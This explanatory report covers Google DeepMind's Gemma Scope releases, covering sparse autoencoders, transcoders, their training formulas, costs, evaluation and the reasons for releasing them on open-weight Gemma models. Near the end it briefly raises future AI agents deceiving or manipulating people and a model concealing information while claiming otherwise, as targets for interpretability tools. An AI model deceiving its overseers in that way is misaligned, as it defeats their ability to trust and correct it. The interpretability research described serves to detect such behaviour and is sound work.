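# Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases: open interpretability tools on open-weight models

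## What did Google DeepMind release, and on which models?

Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are collections of tools for studying what goes on inside a language model. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, trained them on its Gemma models and released them for anyone to download, the first in July 2024 and the second in December 2025. The tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to explain a model's output by examining its internal computations. Those computations need explaining because they depend on billions of numbers that the model learns from a vast amount of text, rather than on instructions a developer wrote by hand. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the first collection, compares the tools to a microscope.

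Both collections are for Gemma only. Google's best-known models carry the name Gemini, and Google has released no such collection for them.

### Gemini and Gemma

Gemini, Google's flagship model family, is closed, so customers can use the models but can't get a copy of them. In the spring of 2026, when Google released a new generation of Gemma, the business and technology news site Verdict listed the ways to access Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come out that February. Companies could use Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise, and consumers could use the Gemini app and NotebookLM. These are all Google's own services. People type prompts and read the answers, or programs send prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API).

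Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of downloadable models. The family's home page, *Gemma*, describes them as lightweight and built from the same technology as Gemini. People download a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that were adjusted during training and determine how the model turns input into output. A model's name usually includes its approximate number of parameters, so Gemma 2 9B has about nine billion.

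"Open-weight" describes the Gemma models more exactly than "open source", because people can run them without seeing the training data. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term and describes the training data only in outline, as web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it offline and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. In *Gemma 4*, the launch post for the newest generation, Google counts more than 100,000 variants that developers have made this way. Interpretability researchers care more about being able to stop the computation partway, read the intermediate numbers, change some of them, and let the computation continue. Gemini's customers can't do this, but they can study the model from the outside by varying the prompt and comparing the answers.

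Steering means changing a model's intermediate numbers to change its behaviour. The picture at the top of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the second collection, shows an example. By default, the model replies that, as a language model, it has no feelings or personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features switched on, it answers as a pirate whose favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the insides of models, lets visitors try this kind of steering in a browser.

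### What the tools look at

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The largest Gemma 4 model has 60 layers and uses a list of 5,376 numbers for each token, according to *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Adam Kruger's blog post about his own work on that model.

Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention stage brings in information from other tokens, and then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately. The numbers at any of these points, for a particular token in a particular text, are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, the activations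 depend on the text.

Activations hold the information a model has computed so far. In an example from Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement, early layers retrieve the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and later layers represent something more abstract, such as whether a text is factual. Researchers call such a concept a feature. The tools' project page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, describes a feature as a detector that activates when the model recognises a specific concept. For example, the phrase "I like cats" would activate a detector for words about cats. This description simplifies the state of knowledge a little, because no one has a list of the features in any large model, and researchers have to infer them from the activations.

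A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. In practice, neurons are active for many unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Early researchers in the field had hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature, as Google DeepMind recounts. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is a hypothesis called superposition. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2, a model may encode more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

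A model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions if it tolerates slight overlaps between them. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A space of 5,376 dimensions has room for at most 5,376 such directions, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Google DeepMind's team thinks a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features. The drawback of fitting in so many is that a single neuron responds to many different directions.

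Overlap between features doesn't cause constant confusion because only a few features are active for any one token. The team writes that a model answering a question about Einstein will use the concept of relativity, while a model writing about omelettes will use the concept of eggs and probably not relativity.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, exploits this. It is a small separate network that takes in one activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength, from a large dictionary that it has learned. The sum has to come close to the original numbers. In the SAEs that Kruger trained, the dictionary holds 43,008 directions, eight times the length of the activation, and only 64 of them may be in use at a time. Training consists of showing the SAE a great many activations and adjusting the dictionary so that the rebuilt version gets closer to the real one. (The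 formulas come in the next section, along with transcoders, a related tool that imitates what an MLP computes.)

No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. People work out what each dictionary entry means afterwards, by looking at the text where it is active. Google DeepMind shows one entry that responds to "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and describes it as "apparently related to idioms". Kruger had two language models, Claude and GPT-4o, label each entry independently.

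The word "apparently" is needed because training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations out of few parts, and Google DeepMind's team says only that researchers hope the best way to do this is to find the features the model really uses. It is therefore safer to use a separate word, "latent", for one unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature of the model. Google DeepMind's announcements use "feature" for both.

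An SAE's dictionary also describes the activations at only one point in one model, and a different model arranges its activations differently. Training an SAE requires many activations, and in practice collecting them requires the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore train SAEs for Gemma, as several people outside Google have done, but only Google can train them for Gemini.

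### Three generations of Gemma, two sets of tools

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, a set of several hundred SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Earlier work with SAEs had mostly dealt with tiny models or a single layer of a larger one.

Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025, for the Gemma 3 generation. This time the tools covered all the sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and included transcoders as well as SAEs. They also covered both the base version of each model, which has only been pretrained to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's short account of the release, adds that every SAE for a base model has a counterpart adapted to the instruction-tuned one. Having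 tools for the instruction-tuned version matters for studying refusals, for instance, because that is the version people chat with. Google's download page, *Gemma Scope 2*, lists the tools under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which allows anyone to reuse them, including commercially, as long as they give credit.

Gemma Scope 2 is for Gemma 3 models, but a January 2026 news report, InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior*, opens by describing the tools as designed to interpret "Gemini 3 models". The same article correctly names Gemma 3 further down. The error is easy to make because Gemini 3 also exists, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would believe that Google had opened its flagship model to outside inspection.

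Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 April 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* (2026). This standard open-source licence lets people, with few conditions, use and modify the model and sell what they build with it. Earlier Gemma models had more restrictive terms, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google launched four sizes, and the Gemma Team's technical report describes a fifth, with 12 billion parameters.

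Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In late July 2026, Google's collections on Hugging Face, where most people download open-weight models, included Gemma 4 and Gemma Scope 2, but no tools for Gemma 4. In August, Google's documentation page, *Gemma Scope*, still offered Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and the original set for Gemma 2. In October, Gemma Scope 2 was still the newest Google DeepMind suite on Neuronpedia, which hosted the public demonstrations of both releases and would be a likely place for a third to appear.

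Google DeepMind could still release tools for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had been out for nine months before its tools appeared, and by October 2026 Gemma 4 had been out for only six. But the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", so a third suite is uncertain.

Outsiders have filled part of the gap. Neuronpedia has a set of Gemma 4 SAEs from May 2026, which it credits in one place to the researcher David Chanin and in another to Decode Research, an organisation that supports the site. One of them covers the residual stream at layer 21 of a small Gemma 4 model and has about 65,000 latents. Kruger's set covers all 60 layers of the largest model and includes labels for 50 selected latents in each layer. But a researcher who wants one consistent set of tools from Google DeepMind across a whole family of models still has to work on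 Gemma 3.

Researchers who want to use the official tools have to work on a noticeably weaker model than Gemma 4. In the Gemma Team's own tests, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, while the largest Gemma 3 model scored 20.8. Gemma 4 also has a dedicated "thinking mode", in which it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. One use that Google DeepMind proposes for Gemma Scope 2 is checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to the computation behind its answer. Researchers can do this on Gemma 3 when it reasons in its replies, but Gemma 4 has no official tools.

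So the published tools cover open models one generation behind Google's latest, and none of its closed models. The rest of the report takes up two questions. The first is what Google protects by confining the tools to Gemma, including what outsiders would have learned about Gemini from SAEs trained on it and how much of that would have mattered to a competitor. The second is what the releases reveal anyway, since Gemma shares research and technology with Gemini, and rival developers can read the accompanying working code and technical paper as easily as safety researchers can.

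## How do the tools work, and what did they cost to build?

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes in an activation and works out how strongly each latent is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The technical paper that Google DeepMind published with the first suite gives a formula for each half:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The intermediate step, f(x), is a list of M strengths, one for each latent, where M is much larger than n. The two W's are tables of learned numbers, and the two b's, called biases, are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so the decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results.

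The encoder first gives each latent a score, which is high when the activation points in that latent's direction. The function σ then turns scores into strengths, and it has to set most of them to zero for the result to be sparse. Early SAEs used a function called ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which replaces every score below a threshold θ with zero. Each latent has its own threshold, which training adjusts:

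JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

### A worked example

Suppose activations are only two numbers long and the dictionary has three directions. The encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no biases. The activation is x = (1.8, 2.4).

| Latent | Direction | Score | Threshold | Strength with JumpReLU | Strength with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
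| B | (0, 1) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To get C's score, the encoder multiplies matching numbers and adds the products: 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3. Only C's score is above its threshold, so the JumpReLU SAE rebuilds the activation as 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which equals x.

With ReLU, all three latents stay active because all three scores are positive. The decoder adds up 1.8 × (1, 0), 2.4 × (0, 1) and 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (3.6, 4.8), twice the right answer. The squared error is 1.8² + 2.4² = 9. A and B are false positives because their scores are positive only due to their directions overlapping with C's.

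A trained ReLU SAE would do better than this, because its biases can push unwanted scores below zero. But a bias also lowers the scores that should count. With biases of −2, −2.5 and −1 in place of the thresholds, A and B drop out, but C's strength falls from 3 to 2. The rebuilt activation is then (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, gives this problem as the reason for the change from ReLU. A threshold determines whether a latent is active without altering its strength, so a JumpReLU SAE can exclude false positives without underestimating the real ones.

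### How training sets the numbers

During training, the SAE's weights, biases and thresholds change so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For the first suite, the loss was:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first part is the squared error. In the second part, ‖f(x)‖₀ is L0, the number of active latents, and λ is the penalty for each one. In the example, the JumpReLU SAE has a loss of λ, since it makes no error and uses one latent. The ReLU SAE without biases has a loss of 9 + 3λ. A higher λ produces a sparser SAE that reconstructs activations less accurately. No single value of λ is right, so Google DeepMind trained several versions for each place in the model.

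Earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active latents instead of their number. This L1 penalty is easier to train with, but it makes the SAE underestimate the latents' strengths. If λ is 1 in the example, the loss is lowest when C's strength is 2.5, because lowering it from 3 reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 in squared error. An L0 penalty is the same whether C's strength is 2.5 or 3, so it doesn't favor the lower value.

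The thresholds make L0 harder to train with. Training adjusts each number in whichever direction lowers the loss. But when C's score is 3, raising its threshold from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by using the average loss over many activations. In a large sample, some of C's scores will lie just above its threshold, so a small rise in the threshold will switch C off in those cases. Each time, this removes λ from the loss but may add squared error. Training estimates the net effect from scores within a narrow window around the threshold, then raises or lowers the threshold accordingly.

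The team compared JumpReLU SAEs with two rival designs on Gemma 2 9B. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents for every token, while JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for some tokens than for others. The team claimed only "a mild improvement" over existing methods.

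A few latents in JumpReLU SAEs were active on more than 10% of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% were this active.

For the second suite, Google DeepMind added a penalty on latents that activate very often, and found that an aggressive version could eliminate all those above the 10% mark. The team also replaced the flat price per latent with a penalty for missing a target number of active latents, T:

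L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/T)(‖f(x)‖₀ − T)²

This lets the team choose a sparsity level directly instead of trying values of λ until one produces it.

### The trouble with sparsity, and Matryoshka training

In the worked example, the decoder also rebuilds x exactly with A at 1.8, B at 2.4 and C off. This incurs a penalty of 2λ, compared with λ for C alone, so training favours C. That is fine if the model has a feature in C's direction. But if the model represents "red" with A's direction and "triangle" with B's, C stands for "red triangle", and the SAE has merged two independent concepts because one latent incurs a smaller penalty than two.

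This merging is called feature composition. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) traces it and several other distortions to the pressure for sparsity. Another is feature splitting, in which a general latent, such as one for punctuation marks, breaks up into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for the general concept.

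Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent specific to "Lily" responded instead. Someone using the general latent to find every mention of a female character would miss Lily without any warning.

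Absorption also reduces the number of latents that need to be active. Suppose the direction for "female" is (1, 0), the direction for what is specific to Lily is (0, 1), and the activation at the word "Lily" is (1, 1). Two latents with those directions reconstruct the activation exactly. But if the Lily latent's direction shifts to halfway between the two, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the "female" latent can stay off.

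Larger dictionaries make these problems worse because they have more room for specialised latents. So a bigger SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately but be less useful.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes the SAE rebuild each activation several times. One attempt uses only a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary, the next uses a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all the attempts:

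L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the version rebuilt from the first m latents, and a sparsity rule applies as before. Suppose the smallest group contains the "female" latent but not the "Lily" latent. At the word "Lily", the squared error for that group is 1² + 1² = 2 if the "female" latent is off, but only 1 if it is active at strength 1. The "Lily" latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the group. The first latents in the dictionary therefore tend to represent general concepts without splitting them, while later latents add detail.

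Bussmann and colleagues tested this on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with groups of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They checked whether latents for a word's first letter failed on particular words, as when a latent for words starting with E doesn't activate on "Elephant". With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the standard one needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train.

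Google DeepMind used a version of this method for the second suite. Its announcement says the method "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", which is a little too strong, because the evidence shows a large reduction in absorption, and the company's own technical paper lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another remaining problem, which is that the same useful latents are not guaranteed to reappear when someone retrains the SAE or changes its sparsity.

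### Tools for following a computation

An SAE shows what a model has computed at one point, but not how the model got there. Researchers who want to trace the steps from prompt to answer look for circuits, which are chains of latents that influence one another. MLPs make circuits hard to trace. An MLP's output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, so how much a latent before the MLP affects one after it depends on the rest of the text.

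A transcoder uses the same formulas as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder, where each latent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back to it.

If researchers also hold the attention stage fixed, they can calculate one transcoder latent's direct effect on another in a later layer by multiplication. Suppose an early latent has a strength of 3 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent reads the direction (1, 0). The early latent then contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the later one's score. Researchers can list these contributions to see which earlier latents made a later one active, and draw the links as a diagram called an attribution graph.

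The Gemma Scope releases include several relatives of the transcoder:

| Tool | What it takes in | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one point | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Skip transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output, partly through a direct linear route |
| Crosscoder | Residual stream activations from several layers | The activations at those same layers |
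| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The inputs to the MLPs at every layer | The outputs of the MLPs at every layer |

A skip transcoder adds one term to the decoder's formula:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The skip connection handles the roughly linear part of what an MLP does, so the latents only need to describe the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to its co-author Nora Belrose. Google DeepMind found that versions with the skip connection predicted MLP outputs more accurately than versions without it at the same sparsity. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the skip versions and calls the connections "strictly beneficial".

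Researchers disagree about whether transcoders are generally better than SAEs. In 2024, Google DeepMind found that its transcoders for Gemma 2 2B disturbed the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLPs' outputs. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small, a much older model, had found the opposite. Google DeepMind suggested several explanations, including that transcoders work less well on modern models and that one of the two groups had made a programming error.

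Later results favour transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) summarises the skip transcoder paper as finding that transcoder latents scored higher for interpretability on average than SAE latents, and that the skip connection made up for transcoders' sometimes weaker reconstruction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. The transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration tried, even though it has the harder task of predicting the MLP output without receiving it as input. But that model was built for the test and isn't Gemma, so the result doesn't settle why the 2024 comparison had the opposite outcome.

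Crosscoders and CLTs are designed for features that a model spreads over several layers. Tools that cover one layer at a time will find pieces of such a feature, or find the same concept repeatedly. A crosscoder covers several layers together and can represent the feature with a single latent. In Google DeepMind's version, each latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers to explain earlier ones.

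CLTs do the same for MLP computations, so they combine the advantages of transcoders and crosscoders. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them and found that they produce simpler attribution graphs than single-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind reports broadly the same result for Gemma 3. In its published example, the model has to complete the abbreviation in the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The CLT needed fewer latents than the single-layer transcoders to account for any given share of the influence on the model's answer.

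Circuit analysis doesn't require CLTs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, used single-layer transcoders to find circuits in the open-weight Qwen-3 models. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because the decoder needs a separate set of numbers for each pair of layers it connects, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size. Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. To save time, it built its multi-layer tools from single-layer ones it had already trained, skipping latents that duplicated a concept from an earlier layer.

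### What each suite contains

For both suites, Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; partial coverage of 27B and of the instruction-tuned 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions |
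| Layers | All 26 layers of 2B and all 42 of 9B; three layers each of 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | Every layer, with a wider choice of tools at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) |
| Sites | All three; residual stream only for 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | All three |
| SAE widths | About 16,000 and 65,000 (2B) or 131,000 (9B) on every layer; up to about 1 million on a few | About 16,000 and 262,000 on every layer; up to about 1 million at the four depths |
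| Number of SAEs | More than 400, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity | No published total; roughly 4,500 in the every-layer sets |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer, with and without skip connections |
| Multi-layer tools | None | Crosscoders over the four depths; CLTs for 270M and 1B |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (PiB) | About 110 petabytes (PB) |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
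| Training compute | About 6 × 10²² operations | Not published |

The figure of 4,500 is an estimate from the suite's contents. Each layer of a model has 12 SAEs, covering three sites, two widths and two levels of sparsity. Counting both base and instruction-tuned versions, that makes 24 per layer, and the five Gemma 3 sizes have about 190 layers in total. This count excludes the extra SAEs at the four depths and all the transcoders.

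The two suites also differ in how Google DeepMind trained the SAEs for instruction-tuned models. For the first suite, it trained the few such SAEs using ordinary pretraining documents with chat formatting added. For the second, it had the Gemma models answer real users' prompts from two public collections, then continued training the base models' SAEs on the resulting activations.

Most users need only a small part of these tools. For finding latents connected with some behaviour, or for steering a model, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a residual stream SAE at one of the four depths, with about 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active at a time. For studying circuits, it recommends the skip transcoders and suggests that researchers may want the narrower ones, because attribution graphs for large models take a lot of computing power.

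### What the suites cost

Google DeepMind has published two consistent figures for the computing power used to build the first suite. The announcement gives about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the technical paper gives "over 20%" of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at 6 × parameters × tokens. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 8 trillion tokens:

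6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of this is about 6.5 × 10²²

The usual figures for GPT-3 are 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of this is about 6.3 × 10²²

Both calculations give roughly 6 × 10²² operations. Gemma 2 9B was trained partly by distillation, which means training it to match the output probabilities of a larger model. Google DeepMind didn't count the compute used to run that larger model in the 15% figure. Including it would put the SAEs' share below 15%.

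The total is also plausible given the size of the individual SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,000 latents has around 0.9 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind trained it on activations from 8 billion tokens. By the same rule, training it took about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total would be enough to train about 1,400 SAEs of this size. The release contains more than 2,000, many of them much narrower.

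Training a single SAE therefore takes fairly little compute. The team processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU v3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, one pass through 8 billion activations takes about a day. The total compute was large because the team repeated this for every layer, site, width and sparsity level.

The project also needed a lot of storage. For each token, the activation at one site in Gemma 2 9B takes about 14 kilobytes, and the model has 126 sites. Storing activations from 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes for one of these sites, and about 17 pebibytes for all the sites in the 2B and 9B models. Extra tokens and the 27B model brought the total to about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind compared in its announcement to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

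The team stored the activations on disk because it calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running Gemma again to regenerate them once. Storing them also let several SAEs train on the same data at once. People who download the suites don't need the stored activations, because the finished SAEs work on activations from the user's own copy of Gemma.

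Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data for the second suite, about five times the 20 PiB (about 22.5 petabytes) it stored for the first. It describes the engineering as harder this time, mainly because of the multi-layer tools, but its technical paper doesn't give a figure for compute.

### How well do the SAEs describe the models?

Google DeepMind's main test of an SAE replaces a real activation in the model with the SAE's rebuilt version and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. This increase in prediction error is called delta loss. An SAE that preserved everything the model needed would have a delta loss of zero.

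The other measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 1. FVU counts all errors the same way, whether or not they affect the model's later behavior.

In the first suite, FVU was roughly similar at all three sites, but residual stream SAEs had a consistently higher delta loss than those for attention and MLP outputs. The team's explanation is that everything a layer passes to later layers goes through the residual stream, so even small errors there hurt the model's performance. A single MLP's output adds only a little to the stream, so the model can tolerate larger errors in it. The second suite showed the same pattern.

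Matryoshka SAEs also show a mismatch between how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how well it preserves the model's predictions. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues with 40 active latents, they explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for standard SAEs. Yet when the researchers spliced each type into the model with more latents active, the model's predictions worsened by about the same amount. Partly to address this mismatch, Google DeepMind gave a few SAEs in the second suite a short extra round of training that also rewarded them for leaving the model's predictions unchanged.

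Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. Among those Google DeepMind tested, delta loss for the first suite was lowest on mathematics problems, possibly because they are formulaic. It was highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the SAEs had trained on mostly English text. These SAEs may therefore be less reliable for studying how Gemma handles other languages.

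These tests don't measure whether people can make sense of the latents. To find out, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave five people examples of text that activated particular latents in Gemma 2 9B, and asked whether each latent mostly had a single meaning. The raters could answer yes, maybe or no. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs received similar ratings. The study covered only five latents from each of 81 SAEs, so it can compare the designs in general but reveals little about any individual SAE.

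An automated test covered far more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. The researchers gave Gemini Flash examples of text where a latent was active, and it wrote an explanation of the latent. It then used the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on each token, and the researchers measured how closely the predictions matched the actual activations. The three designs again had similar scores.

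This test has two weaknesses. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write its explanations, although it didn't see the true values while predicting. An SAE with random, untrained weights also scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained SAEs. A positive score for a latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something real.

For the second suite, Google DeepMind used a language model instead of human raters. The model wrote an explanation of each latent and then had to pick out, from a shuffled list, the texts that activated that latent. Latents that were active less often tended to get higher interpretability scores. Wider SAEs and those with more active latents rebuilt activations better but had similar interpretability scores.

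Both technical papers state that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Delta loss and FVU measure how much information an SAE keeps, and the ratings measure whether its latents have recognisable meanings. Neither kind of measurement shows whether SAEs find the true concepts in a model, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. By 2025 the team was asking for practical tasks that researchers could use to compare SAEs with simpler methods.

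## What reasons did DeepMind give for releasing them?

Google DeepMind said it released both suites to help researchers outside the company. In its technical paper on the first suite, it describes its "main goal" as helping the wider safety and interpretability communities learn more about interpretability and how it can make models safer.

### What outside researchers lacked

Outsiders already had ways to study activations that took less compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements, to detect a single concept. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. They can make one by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set.

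Google DeepMind argued that the expense and difficulty of training SAEs were "limiting the ambition of interpretability research". Unlike a probe, an SAE can find concepts that no one thought to look for, but it is much larger. For Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,000 latents consists of around 0.9 billion numbers, compared with about 3,600 for a probe or steering vector.

This argument is stronger for a whole suite than for a single SAE, which takes fairly little compute to train. It has also weakened over time, because someone outside Google can now train SAEs for every layer of a fairly large model. Adam Kruger did this for the largest Gemma 4 model, though without the range of tools and dictionary sizes in Google DeepMind's suites.

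A shared suite also helps researchers compare results, and would do so even if computing were cheaper. Retraining an SAE doesn't reliably produce the same latents, so two groups that each train their own may struggle to compare theirs. People who use the same suite can refer to a latent by its number. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists its examples this way, including feature 50705 at layer 53 of the largest chat model.

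Other companies had already trained SAEs on large models, but many of those models were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't use the SAEs. Google DeepMind cites examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone could read about the latents these companies had found, but without the model, no one else could run new text through it to check that a latent responded as described, or switch the latent on to see what happened. The team's paper says this made it harder for the community to build on the work. SAEs for Gemini would have had the same drawback.

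Existing SAEs for modern models also tended to cover just one layer, which isn't enough to trace a circuit. Suppose a model completes "The City of Light is" with "Paris". An early layer might recognise the nickname, a middle layer might connect it with the city, and a late layer might prepare the word for output. An SAE at the late layer would show that the concept of Paris was present but not where it came from. To trace its origin, researchers would need tools for the earlier layers as well.

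The team therefore calls a comprehensive suite "essential" for ambitious work such as circuit analysis. It suggests that such work may be needed to explain chain of thought, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, or in-context learning, when it picks up a task from examples in the prompt. So the cost of training SAEs was the biggest obstacle for researchers who wanted to study circuits.

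### What the research was meant to achieve

In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind said it hoped outside researchers would apply the tools to hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, and jailbreaking, in which a user finds a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety training. It also raised the possibility that future autonomous AI agents could deceive or manipulate people.

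The hope depends on reading things from a model's activations that its answers don't reveal. For example, if a model had a feature for not recognising a person's name, a developer could check for it before trusting a biography the model had written. If a model had a feature for concealing information, a safety team could look for it while the model claimed to be hiding nothing. No one knew in 2024 whether SAEs would find such features reliably.

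The technical paper calls SAEs "still an immature technique" and says researchers must solve many problems before these uses become possible. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote a list of open problems for the paper, and some are invitations for outsiders to look for faults in SAEs. They include whether SAEs really find the "true" concepts in a model and how robust claims about the meanings of latents are. So the release was partly a request for help in finding out whether the method worked.

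### Why Gemma, and what Google gains

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the safety team's work, that the team chose Gemma 2 because it was at a "sweet spot" of size. They considered it small enough for academics to work with fairly easily, and large enough to show interesting high-level behaviour.

The memory requirements support the first half of this claim. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 9B takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics card, and an SAE with 131,000 latents adds about 2 gigabytes. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs with four bytes per number but found that using two made a negligible difference to their accuracy.

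The other half reflects the team's earlier disappointment with Tracr, a tool it had built for making small transformers whose workings are known in advance. Shah and colleagues say people used Tracr less than the team had hoped because its models are so different from normally trained ones. Gemma doesn't have this problem, since it is a real product.

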